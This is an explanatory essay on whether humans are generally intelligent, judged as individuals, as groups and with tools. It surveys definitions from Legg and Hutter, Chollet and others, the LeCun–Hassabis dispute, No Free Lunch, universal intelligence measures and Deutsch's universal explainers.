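# Are humans generally intelligent? Individuals, groups and people with technology

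## What the question means

General intelligence is the ability to learn and do many different kinds of cognitive task. Humans are the usual example, but people dispute whether they qualify, because each person fails at many tasks that other people, other animals or cheap machines do easily.

Stuart Armstrong argued in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, that humans are very far from being general intelligences. They can solve many problems presented in a format that suits human learning, but would probably have no hope of predicting what a complicated, randomly chosen Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer program) will do. He thought that humans with computers, and humans in societies and organisations, were "certainly closer" to general intelligences than individuals are, but that they had their own blind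 spots, such as bad incentives in institutions and misunderstandings between people and computers. Armstrong wondered whether all these failings arise because generalising intelligence is very hard.

A commenter objected that nothing with limited computing power can predict random Turing machines, so people's failure to do so is little evidence about people in particular. Humans also specialise in hundreds or thousands of fields that evolution never prepared them for, such as chemical engineering and programming. Armstrong granted that humans are extremely successful, but held that they do not rank particularly high on any measure of intelligence not modelled on humans. Both may well be right, since they seem to mean different things by "general".

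### Three meanings of "general"

The most demanding meaning is universal intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and summarized them as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where an environment can be any situation, task or problem. They then widened the range to every environment a computer program could generate. Universal intelligence is good performance across this whole range, including environments unlike the ones people live in. This is roughly the scale on which Armstrong expected people to score very low.

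Human-range generality is a more modest idea. It means competence across the tasks that people can understand and learn, whether or not it extends to other tasks. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, uses "generality" in roughly this sense, for the ability to handle entirely new tasks that fit within human experience. He calls this general only "in a limited sense" and reserves "universality" for the ability to handle any task that something could practically tackle in our universe. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, call this approach circular because it defines generality in human terms and then treats humans as the model of it. (One of them is the AI researcher Yann LeCun. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind,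 has accused him of confusing general with universal intelligence.) The objection weakens any attempt to use human-range generality as proof that humans are general, but it matters less if the term is only a name for the range of things people can learn, which includes a great deal that isn't instinctive.

Psychologists use "general" in a different sense. Charles Spearman noticed early in the twentieth century that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and the g factor, with g for "general", is the statistical factor that reflects this pattern. It measures how people differ from one another, not how wide a range of tasks the best of them could cope with, which is why Armstrong called the name a misnomer. Chollet compares it to physical fitness. If a large number of people did sprints, marathons, swimming and sit-ups, their results would correlate, and a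 statistician could extract a factor of general fitness. That would not mean that a very fit person could handle any physical task, such as one on the surface of Venus. Chollet adds that intelligence tests contain only tasks that humans can do.

The AI debate about general intelligence has largely proceeded without reference to psychologists' work. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls this somewhat surprising, since psychologists already had a definition. So a writer who cites g as evidence that humans are general and another who cites random Turing machines as evidence that they are not can argue for a long time without addressing the same question.

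A woman may reason well about contracts, engines and other people and still be unable to multiply two ten-digit numbers in her head. Chollet gives ten-digit multiplication as an example of a task that demands more working memory than people have. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) opens *Human ≠ AGI* with an easier example, 317 × 913, which he says most people could not do either. By the universal standard, her failure counts against her; a very cheap machine can do the multiplication, and there are countless other tasks like it. By the human-range standard, the result depends on where one draws the edge of the range. She understands the task, but hardly anyone can do it mentally, so one judge might record a gap in her competence and another might exclude the task. Her failure hardly matters for her g factor, because nearly everyone else fails too, so her standing among them barely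 changes and she may be one of the highest scorers in the country.

### Whose intelligence

Give her a pencil and paper and the difficulty goes away. Long multiplication of two ten-digit numbers comes to a hundred small products and some careful adding up, which a patient schoolchild can manage. Whether *she* can do the task now depends on whether the paper counts as part of what we are assessing. There are at least five things one might be assessing:

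- The unaided individual, who has only a body and a brain. Unaided does not mean untaught: the times tables in her head came from other people.
- The aided individual, who also has external tools, anything from paper to an AI model.
- The pooled group, whose members work separately and share the credit for every task that at least one of them solves. They need never meet.
- The interacting group, whose members work on a task together. They can correct each other and divide the labour, and they can also talk each other into mistakes.
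- A whole culture, whose knowledge and techniques build up over generations and sit in no single head.

Yampolskiy's claim that humans are not general intelligences is mostly about people without computers, though he thinks a simple calculator would not help them much with the tasks he has in mind. He also points out that abilities do not pass easily from one person to another, so no individual has all the abilities that people have between them. In 2020 he thought that a single system combining all the AI abilities of the day would outperform any one person on average across all possible problems, "but perhaps not humanity as a whole seen as a single agent". Chollet notes that companies, markets and science as an institution all fit the accepted definitions of intelligence. He thinks people don't call them intelligent because they are not human-like enough.

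Tools cause a similar difficulty in tests of AI systems. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose testing AI systems together with their built-in tools. They concede that this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. They say the people in the comparison should at least have the same tools as the machine.

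The plural "humans" covers all of these bearers, so it is easy to confuse them. "Humans invented aircraft" is true if some people did it, by any means. "A human can invent an aircraft" means that a single person, presumably an ordinary one, has that ability, and this claim needs much better evidence. The Wright brothers had a workshop, a mechanic who built their engine, and decades of other people's published work on flight. Their success is evidence about an interacting group with tools, in a culture already working on the problem. It doesn't show what either brother could have done alone, or what a randomly chosen neighbour could have done with the same workshop.

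Claims about learning have the same ambiguity. Goldfeder and colleagues describe a common argument that human intelligence is general because it can specialise in any task, whether medicine, advanced mathematics, plumbing or chess. That might mean that for every trade, somebody can learn it, or that at least one person, perhaps everyone, can learn every trade. The first claim is weaker and can be true even if the second is false. One reason to doubt the second, offered by Yampolskiy, is that only a tiny fraction of people can do research at the forefront of quantum physics.

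### Doing a task and being able to learn it

Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, and treat this as a question of time scale. If an agent must succeed at once, the result mostly reflects experience, so the adult does better. If it has unlimited time, it may need very little intelligence, since it can often succeed by trying one possible solution after another. They take intelligence to be the ability to learn and adapt as quickly as the problem allows. Ordinary intelligence tests do not measure this ability directly. Legg and Hutter call them static tests, meaning sets of one-off problems, and someone with a great capacity to learn but little schooling can do badly on them. In a dynamic test, the examiner gives feedback after each attempt and watches how the person adapts, but such tests cost more to run and are more open to examiner bias.

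A person's skill is fairly good evidence of their ability to learn. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have acquired the skill and, Chollet argues, could have acquired many others in the same way. The inference fails for a chess program, whose makers may have written the skill in directly. It also gets weaker for people as the claim about what they can learn gets broader. Yampolskiy mentions that people have memorised 100,000 digits of pi using special mnemonics, so a task that looks impossible for an unaided individual may just be one that hardly anybody has practised. But practice takes time, and someone who could learn any one of a thousand such skills could not learn them all. Yampolskiy suggests estimating how fast an average person picks up a task, and counting it as beyond human learning if 120 years would not be enough.

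Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of artificial general intelligence by whether the system must do tasks or learn them, and by which tasks it must cover: anything, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. Together these give eight possible meanings of "general", and they leave open whether the subject is a person or a civilisation.

Capability is the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, and generality is how evenly it succeeds across kinds of task. A calculator is very capable at arithmetic but has almost no generality. Somebody who can cook a meal, follow a map, calm a child and fill in a tax form, none of it brilliantly, is general but not highly capable. Goldfeder and colleagues say that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is not objectively good at chess, because computers play so much better. By itself,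 this point is about the limits of human capability at one task, and it takes more argument to reach a conclusion about how many things people can do. Any measure of generality also has to account for the fact that an agent that failed equally at everything would be perfectly even.

### Degree and kind

Two things differ in degree when one has more of something they both have, and in kind when one has a capacity the other lacks. A twelve-digit calculator differs in degree from an eight-digit one. A programmable computer differs in kind from both, because it can follow instructions for tasks its makers never thought of, and a calculator can't do that however many digits are added.

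Which of these comparisons describes a person and a chimpanzee, a person before and after learning to write, or one engineer and an engineering firm? Chollet holds that general intelligence is a spectrum and that it makes no sense to ask whether a system simply has it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, agree that it is a matter of degree, but add that it varies along so many dimensions, one for each sort of goal and environment, that there is no neutral way to combine them into a single scale. Others suspect that humans have some central capacity for learning new domains that chimpanzees lack, or have far too little of. The fact that nobody is perfectly general does not settle the question, since every real computer has finite memory and fails at some tasks, yet still differs in kind from a calculator.

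### Humans as the yardstick

Much of the interest in this question comes from AI, where most definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) compare machines with people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) requires the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Burnell and colleagues say AI systems should be both highly capable and highly general, and use human abilities as a key reference point for both. They propose testing each system on ten faculties, such as perception, memory and reasoning, and comparing its results with those of a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school.

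One of the results they describe is a system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties. At least half of humans would fail this test, because half the sample falls below the median on any one faculty. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would pass. Abilities correlate, so the true share is presumably a good deal higher, but the standard still describes a fairly unusual person. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten would resemble a group with a different specialist for each faculty more than it would resemble one person. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, distinguishes two such milestones. A machine might reach the human baseline and only later match "the combined intellectual capability of all of humanity".

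Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, doubts that "human-level" has a definite meaning. People differ in culture, schooling and available tools, and there is no standard set of tasks or fixed limit on time and equipment for measuring what a human can do. He argues that generality is always relative to a set of tasks and the resources allowed, and that a claim that leaves these out is undefined rather than false.

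## Mathematical arguments about how general any mind can be

In December 2025, two prominent AI researchers argued in public about whether human intelligence is general. Yann LeCun, then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder, he thinks people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and our sense of being general is "simply an illusion". He used chess as an example. Playing well requires searching a branching tree of moves and replies, and people don't have the speed or memory to search much of it. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with Manyika, he said that if people had general intelligence, nobody could buy a 30-dollar gadget that beats them at chess.

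Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. In his view, a system is general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and today's large AI models approximately fit this description, in other words that they are roughly Turing-complete (able to carry out any computation, given unlimited time and memory). He also found it amazing that humans, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all, along with science and the 747.

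Thousands of people designed the 747, and chess developed over centuries in several countries, so both, like the Wright brothers' aircraft, are evidence about groups and cultures. Magnus Carlsen, whom Hassabis also mentioned, is a better example of what Hassabis meant to show, because Carlsen acquired his skill as an individual, though with much help from other people's books and games.

### The case against calling humans general

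Goldfeder and colleagues set out LeCun's side of the argument at more length in a February 2026 paper. They reject two reasons for calling humans general. One is that an ordinary educated adult can do a wide range of things, such as planning, moving about and thinking abstractly. They answer that this adult can't play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. The other reason is that human intelligence can specialise in any given task, and they cite Carlsen's chess as a counterexample. If the best human specialist loses to programs that are not particularly difficult to write, then people's ability to adapt is limited, at least in this case, to a level well below what a computer can easily reach.

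Their charge of circularity applies to both reasons. People who say that humans can specialise in "any" task tend to give examples such as medicine, mathematics or plumbing, which are on the list because humans do them, and nobody includes echolocation. The criticism is fair, but the paper's own account has a similar weakness. In that account, humans adapt superbly "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address", yet humans did not evolve to do medicine or mathematics. If these tasks fall within the range because they draw on abilities that did evolve, then the range is whatever people turn out to be able to learn, and saying that humans adapt well within it is just as circular.

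Goldfeder and colleagues deny that they have confused two kinds of intelligence, and say that humans have neither. They doubt that the brain is approximately Turing-complete, but think it would make little difference if it were. They argue that people, with finite memory, time and attention, can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems", and feel general only because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether limits on resources should count. Hassabis sets them aside to ask what the brain's architecture could learn in principle, while his critics think these limits are why humans aren't general.

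They would replace the goal of artificial general intelligence with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system has it if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast the system learns new skills, and they leave "useful" undefined. They expect such systems to consist of specialised parts, and write that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the one that folds our laundry. But their definition is at least as broad as what many other people mean by general intelligence, so their disagreement with those people is partly about the word "general".

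### Counting functions

LeCun gave part of the arithmetic behind the "tiny sliver" in *Yann LeCun*, a 2019 AI Podcast interview. An optic nerve has about a million fibres. Suppose each fibre is either on or off at any moment. The signal reaching the brain is then a string of a million bits, and there are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible strings, a number about 301,000 digits long. Recognising a pattern, such as a face, means answering yes or no to each string. A complete set of answers, one for every possible string, is called a Boolean function.

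With two fibres there would be four strings (00, 01, 10 and 11), each of which could get either answer, so there would be $2^4 = 16$ functions. With a million fibres there are $2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$. (The transcript of the interview gives two to the one million, which is the number of strings. The correct figure is vastly larger and only helps LeCun's case.)

Now for the brain. LeCun allows it $10^{14}$ synapses, each described by 32 bits, which makes $3.2 \times 10^{15}$ bits in total. There are at most $2^{3.2 \times 10^{15}}$ ways to fill in that many bits. If each way fixes one function, brains of this size can compute at most $2^{3.2 \times 10^{15}}$ functions between them. As a share of all the functions, this is

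$$\frac{2^{3.2 \times 10^{15}}}{2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}} \approx 2^{-10^{301{,}030}}.$$

LeCun concludes that "we are ridiculously specialized". The estimates are rough, but the exponent on the right would look exactly the same even if the brain held a trillion times more information than he assumes.

If we repeat the count for everyone alive, with people working separately, the ceiling doesn't move, because $2^{3.2 \times 10^{15}}$ already covers every possible way of wiring a brain of this size, including everyone's. If eight billion people somehow worked as one enormous brain, they would have about $2.6 \times 10^{25}$ bits, and their share of the functions would still be about $2^{-10^{301{,}030}}$. The same is true of a computer that stored one bit in every atom in the observable universe.

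Another way to compare them is by how many on-or-off inputs an arbitrary function can have before a machine runs out of room to store it. Each extra input doubles the number of answers the machine has to store.

| Machine | Bits | Most inputs for which any function would fit | Largest square black-and-white picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| One brain | $3.2 \times 10^{15}$ | 51 | 7 × 7 pixels |
| Eight billion brains working as one | $2.6 \times 10^{25}$ | 84 | 9 × 9 pixels |
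| One bit for each atom in the observable universe | about $10^{80}$ | 265 | 16 × 16 pixels |

On this test, all of humanity can handle only a slightly larger icon than one person can, and even the universe can't handle an image as large as a passport photo. The count is correct, but if it shows that humans are specialised, it shows the same of everything physical. We therefore can't use it to determine whether individuals are less general than civilisations, or whether humans are less general than any machine that could be built.

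Nearly all of the functions in LeCun's count also have no pattern, so the only way to specify one is to list its answer for every string. Most of the strings would look like static, and nobody will ever see them. Somebody who saw ten different images a second for eighty years would see about 25 billion. Recording an arbitrary yes or no for each would take 25 billion bits, less than a hundred-thousandth of what LeCun allows the brain. Nobody could actually learn 25 billion arbitrary answers, but the count leaves out limits on learning. The brain's astronomical shortfall in the count comes almost entirely from strings that never turn up.

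LeCun replies, in effect, that people are bound to find the missing tasks strange because they can't imagine tasks outside their comprehension. He compares people's knowledge of the world to their knowledge of a gas. They can measure its pressure and temperature, which is very little information compared with the position and momentum of every molecule, and they call the rest heat. There may be strong structure in how the molecules move that people are not wired to perceive. This is a better argument than the count, because a different mind might be able to learn a task with hidden structure. But such structure is only a possibility, and counting more functions doesn't make it more likely.

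### No Free Lunch

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the No Free Lunch theorems, a family of results from the 1990s about learning and optimisation, which they take to rule out any system that is good at literally everything. The most relevant version is about learning to sort things into two classes. As Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved that every learner averages 50% accuracy on examples it has not seen, if all possible problems count equally.

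The two-fibre case is small enough to prove in full. There are 16 functions. A learner sees the correct answers for 00, 01 and 10, and has to guess the answer for 11. Suppose the answers it sees are no, yes, yes. Two of the 16 functions fit:

- "Yes if at least one fibre is on", which gives yes for 11.
- "Yes if exactly one fibre is on", which gives no for 11.

Whatever the learner guesses, it is right for one of these functions and wrong for the other. If it guesses at random, saying yes with probability $p$, it is right with probability $p$ for one and $1-p$ for the other, which averages to a half. Each of the eight possible sets of answers for the first three strings leaves exactly two functions, which differ only on 11. So over all 16 functions every learner, whether an individual or a group and however intelligent, averages exactly 50% on the fourth string. The same pairing works with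 a million fibres, because every function that gives yes for an unseen string has a partner that gives no for it and matches everywhere else.

An AI system can't escape the theorem by containing many algorithms and choosing among them, although Yampolskiy (2021) suggests in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* that it could. Such a system is itself a learner, and the proof doesn't depend on how a learner arrives at its guess. For the same reason, a group of people can't escape the theorem by consulting the member who knows most about the problem.

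The usual reply is that problems are not equally likely in the real world. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Chollet points out that "every possible problem" here means a uniform distribution over problems, and that our universe, with its particular laws of physics, is a specialised environment. Seeing two-thirds of a pattern normally helps us predict the rest, but it doesn't help in the two-fibre world, because the average gives every possible continuation equal weight. The theorem's conclusion that nobody can learn from experience therefore follows from assuming a world in which experience is useless.

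Goldblum and colleagues made this reply precise using Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces it, so data with a pattern has low complexity and can be compressed. But of all strings of a given length, at most one in 512 has a program at least ten bits shorter than the string itself. A problem drawn uniformly at random is therefore almost certain to be incompressible, and Goldblum and colleagues proved that, given enough data, no model of limited size can do appreciably better than chance on such a problem.

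Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels in a variety of real datasets, and in most cases got them well below the size that random labels would need. They also trained networks designed for images on tables of data, such as airline delays and clicks on web pages, rearranged into the shape of a picture. These tables have no spatial structure, but the networks still learned well enough for the researchers to prove guarantees about their performance on new cases. Language models, even untrained ones with random weights, gave higher probability to simple number sequences than to complicated ones. The researchers conclude that a single learner with a wide range of possible answers and a preference for simple ones can do well on many different kinds of real problem.

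This removes the theorem as an objection to broad learners, human or artificial, but it doesn't show that humans are such learners. People also collected the datasets, presumably hoping to find something in them, so LeCun could say that the sample leaves out whatever people are blind to. Yampolskiy cites work by the physicist Max Tegmark and colleagues that gives some reason to think the simplicity is in the world as well. They trace the success of neural networks partly to features of physics such as symmetry and locality (the tendency of things to depend mostly on what is near them).

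### Spreading a limited budget

Goldfeder and colleagues have a second version of the argument, which doesn't need a uniform distribution. If an agent spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, the amount for each task approaches zero. An agent that concentrates on a few tasks will do better at those. This would be decisive if effort spent on one task never helped with another, but learning to read helps a person learn law, chemistry and cookery. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, but add that it can do harm when they compete for the same capacity. Experiments are needed to find out how these gains and losses balance for people.

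Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *I.G.*, starts from the same difficulty. A creature with limited resources must favour some problems over others, which seems to imply that general intelligence can't exist, yet people and other animals show something that looks a lot like it. His solution is to call an agent general if it succeeds at all kinds of task up to a certain level of difficulty.

To turn this into a number, let $p(h)$ be the share of tasks of difficulty $h$ that the agent can do. Its capability $C$ is the total area under this curve. Its generality is

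$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2m - C^2}}, \qquad \text{where } m = \int_0^\infty h\,p(h)\,dh.$$

The quantity $m$ is larger when more of the agent's successes are on harder tasks. Suppose Ann can do every task up to difficulty 10 and none harder. Her capability is 10, $m$ is 50, and the expression under the root is $100 - 100 = 0$, so her generality is infinite. Ben can do half the tasks at every level up to difficulty 20. His capability is also 10, but $m$ is 100, so his generality is only 0.1. Ben can do some tasks that Ann can't, but he fails at half of the easiest ones. By this measure, an agent with limited resources can be perfectly general, and the budget argument only limits how difficult the tasks it can do are.

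How general people look then depends a good deal on how difficulty is measured. Hernández-Orallo allows it to be measured either from the tasks themselves, for instance by the resources needed to solve them, or by how well some population does on them. If the population is human, the easy tasks will be the ones most people can do, so people will look general almost automatically. If difficulty is the amount of computing a task requires, multiplying 317 by 913 is very easy and recognising a friend across the street is hard, so most people are more like Ben than they might have expected.

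### Giving simple environments more weight

Legg and Hutter keep the full range of computable environments but don't count them equally. They picture an agent that exchanges signals with an environment. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one of their examples a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the player keeps the coins as a reward for guessing correctly. Their measure of universal intelligence is

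$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $\pi$ is the agent: a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action. It could be a program, or a person pressing keys.
- $\mu$ is an environment: a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, based on what has happened so far.
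- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, a number from 0 to 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight. Each additional bit of program halves it.
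- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the sum of all these weighted rewards, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights reward agents for applying Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Almost everyone would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also gives 2, 4, 6, 8, and then 58. Without some preference for simplicity, there would be no reason to choose 10, and No Free Lunch would apply again.

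This makes LeCun's examples much less damaging, because each of his patternless functions has so little weight that failing at it barely lowers the score. Even chess doesn't count for much, since describing its rules takes a fairly long program. Legg and Hutter note that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, would get a very low score because it can do only one rather complicated thing. A crude program that just keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards would score higher. Carlsen would lose very little for being worse than a computer at chess and might gain a lot from being able to learn almost any simple game.

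Nobody can say what a human would score, because no program can compute $K$ for every environment and the measure can only be approximated. The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and chooses the action with the best expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, so every real agent, including any human, scores below the maximum.

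Even that question lacks a fixed answer, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. In the formula, the language is set by a reference machine, the universal computer chosen to run the programs. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the machine changes every $K$ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two machines, and that this constant is small for reasonable machines. For measuring the complexity of long programs, a small constant matters little, since ten bits is a tiny fraction of a million.

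Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that a difference that hardly matters for measuring complexity can decide the entire ranking of agents. In one environment they use, everything depends on the agent's first action. If it does A, it receives the maximum reward forever ("heaven"), and if it does B, it receives nothing forever ("hell"). Suppose this environment is given 99.9% of the weight and all the others shrink to a thousandth of what they had. Any agent that starts with A then scores above 0.999 and any agent that starts with B scores below 0.001, whatever else they can do. Shrinking an environment's weight to a thousandth is the same as adding only about ten bits to its program.

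They used this trick to give AIXI a score near zero on a machine where other agents score near 1. With a slightly more elaborate trick, they showed that for any computable way of behaving, some reference machine gives it a score as close as you like to the maximum. That machine gives heavy weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent sticks to the favoured behaviour, but sends the agent to hell the first time it does anything else. The favoured behaviour can be doing nothing, so even a rock can score near the maximum on some machine. If a computer could in principle reproduce a particular person's choices, some reference machine would also give that person a score near the maximum.

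Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory account of what a natural machine to use instead would be. One attempt looked for a stable average over all universal machines, but no such average exists. Another idea is to allow only machines that need a short translation program to or from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard machine. Ten years after Leike and Hutter's proofs, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats that AIXI may never learn to act optimally if its weights are badly chosen. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects using Occam's razor to weight those environments.

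Without weights, one agent would count as more general than another only if it did at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter proved that this never happens. For any two agents that behave differently, some environment rewards the choice one of them makes and punishes the other's. This holds even for a person and a team of experts with a supercomputer, since some environment rewards only the person's mistakes. To call the team more general, we first have to judge that some environments matter more than others, and the mathematics can't supply that judgement.

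### Learning whatever any other agent can learn

Yampolskiy also avoids weights, but he does it by asking what an agent can learn rather than how well it scores on average. In his 2021 paper he calls an agent general if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. A single task that some agent can learn and no human can is then enough to show that humans are not general. He offers several that AI systems had already learned, including predicting a person's age, sex and smoking status from a picture of the retina, and working out a password from the sound of typing. Dogs can also smell things that people can't, and Yampolskiy thinks humans can't learn to speak animal "languages", so humans can't learn everything that other animals can either.

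He needs only one example to hold, and there are clearer ones than his. No unaided person will ever memorise a list of a trillion random digits, which a computer can do in minutes. His own examples could be disputed. Nobody has spent thirty years practising full-time at telling smokers from non-smokers by their retinas, and people may turn out to be better at it than they expect.

But this kind of example counts against every other finite agent too. An agent with room for $N$ bits of memory can be in at most $2^N$ states, and there are $2^{N+1}$ strings of $N+1$ bits. Two of those strings must therefore leave it in the same state, and it can't recall both correctly, though an agent with one more bit of memory can. Yampolskiy limits his standard to what an agent can learn efficiently, but storing one more bit is efficient, so the example still applies. No finite agent is general in his sense,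 whether it is one person or humanity with all its libraries and data centres.

Unlimited memory wouldn't be enough either. Suppose a program predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s. We can construct a sequence that it always gets wrong by running the program and making each digit the opposite of its prediction. This procedure makes the sequence computable, so a second program could consider it as one of a few possibilities, recognise it after some digits and predict it perfectly from then on. The second program can therefore learn something that the first can't. We can construct a sequence like this for any program, including the second. So no program of any size meets the standard, and that includes the superintelligent AI that Yampolskiy describes, which can learn anything that anything can learn, if it is a program.

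Yampolskiy also has a weaker notion, of being general within a limited set of domains. He says that dolphins, elephants, mice and humans are all general in this sense, in overlapping but different sets. This notion has the opposite problem. If the domains are whichever ones the agent can learn, then everything that learns is general, including a thermostat that can learn its owner's preferred temperature. Majumdar describes the same dilemma for the idea of a universal problem solver. If the set of problems has no limits, it includes some that no algorithm can solve, such as deciding for every program whether it will ever stop. If we restrict the set until success becomes possible, then all the substance of the claim is in how we restricted it.

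The definition is more useful for comparing agents than for deciding whether each one is general. We can call one agent at least as general as another if it can learn everything the other can. Many pairs, such as a person and a dog, can't be ranked because each can learn something the other can't. A pooled group is by definition credited with whatever any of its members can learn, so it is at least as general as each member, and more general than any member who can't learn something another member can. An interacting group may not be as general as each of its members, because they can hinder one another.

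## Whether some things are beyond human understanding

Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that the human brain is even approximately Turing-complete. This doubt does not apply to a person with unlimited paper and time. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) modelled what is now called the Turing machine on a person doing sums. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) notes that many thousands of people then did calculations for a living and were called "computers".

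### A person with unlimited paper

Turing imagined this worker writing symbols on a long strip of paper divided into squares. The worker can take in only so many symbols at a glance (telling 9999999999999999 from 999999999999999 requires counting) and has a finite number of states of mind. At each step, the worker changes one symbol or looks at a nearby square, and may also change state of mind. The symbols in view and the current state of mind determine the next step. Turing argued that a machine with one internal setting for each state of mind could therefore do the same work.

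This shows that a machine can do what the person does. The converse is easier to show because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a program for a Turing machine is a list of exact instructions that a person can follow without insight or ingenuity. The person needs only one program, because Turing also described a universal machine, which reads a description of any other machine from its tape and does what that machine would do. The mathematician Yurii Rogozhin later found a universal machine with 22 rules. A person with those rules written down and endless paper and patience could carry out any computation that any computer can.

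LeCun accepted this point in his reply to Hassabis on X. He wrote that a properly trained human brain with an infinite supply of pens and paper is Turing-complete, but horribly inefficient for most problems.

Very little of the ability is in the person's head. Turing observed that the person could stop after every step, forget everything, and carry on later from a written note of what to do next. The paper would then hold the whole state of the computation, and a different person could do each step. A person has only finitely many states of mind, so without paper they will fail at any calculation that requires remembering more than they can hold. People are therefore Turing-complete only with an aid such as paper, and this is weak evidence of intelligence, since a careful eight-year-old might follow 22 rules as well as a professor.

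### What a lifetime allows

A person who carried out one step of a computation every second for 120 years, Yampolskiy's limit, without sleeping or making a mistake, would complete about $3.8 \times 10^9$ steps. A processor that runs a billion steps a second would complete the same number in about four seconds.

His example is telling smokers from non-smokers by pictures of their retinas. An AI system trained to do this uses a type of network that needs about five billion multiplications for a picture of ordinary size. At one multiplication a second, a person would need nearly 160 years for a single picture. Ten thousand people could share the multiplications and finish in about six days, working in shifts around the clock. Extra people can't speed up a computation in which every step depends on the result of the one before, but with Turing's notes they could take over from one another for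 as many generations as they liked.

The argument is weaker evidence about what people can *learn*, because it only rules out following the computer's method by hand. Simulating on paper how a brain recognises a friend would also take many lifetimes, yet people recognise friends in under a second. To prove that a task is beyond human learning, Yampolskiy would have to show that every possible method takes too long, and he doesn't show this for the retina task. It can be shown for memorising a trillion random digits, since just reading them at one a second would take about 32,000 years.

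### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, thinks limits of speed and memory hardly matter. He calls people universal explainers, meaning that a person can in principle come to understand anything that any being can. In a podcast interview, Patel's *David Deutsch*, he divided the argument into hardware and software.

The hardware half of Deutsch's argument starts from the claim that brains are Turing-complete, so their only limits are speed and memory. Both can be extended. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. One objection is that some ideas might need a special kind of brain. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that aliens could grasp something as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch replies that any special piece of brain is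 still a computer that exchanges signals with the rest, so an artificial device could compute the same signals and give a person the missing ability.

The software half is about how people create knowledge. Deutsch told Naval in another interview, *David Deutsch* (2023), that biological evolution can only produce things through a series of steps that each work. Bombardier beetles squirt boiling water at their enemies, which could evolve because squirting cold water is somewhat useful and squirting warm water is a little more useful. There is no such thing as a partly functional campfire, and no other species has ever made a campfire. People can make them because they can imagine things that don't exist yet, and can go through any number of useless ideas on the way to a useful one.

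An example from Deutsch's 2011 book, *The Beginning of Infinity*, shows why he calls this a threshold. Tallies and Roman numerals are only practical for numbers up to some size. Place-value notation, with ten digits whose meaning depends on position, can express every whole number. It is hardly more complicated than the older systems, but no further improvement could extend its range. Deutsch thinks the ability to invent and criticise explanations made the same jump from limited to unlimited range, so a being that has it can explain whatever is explicable. He told Naval that assuming some more powerful way of creating knowledge amounts to invoking the supernatural.

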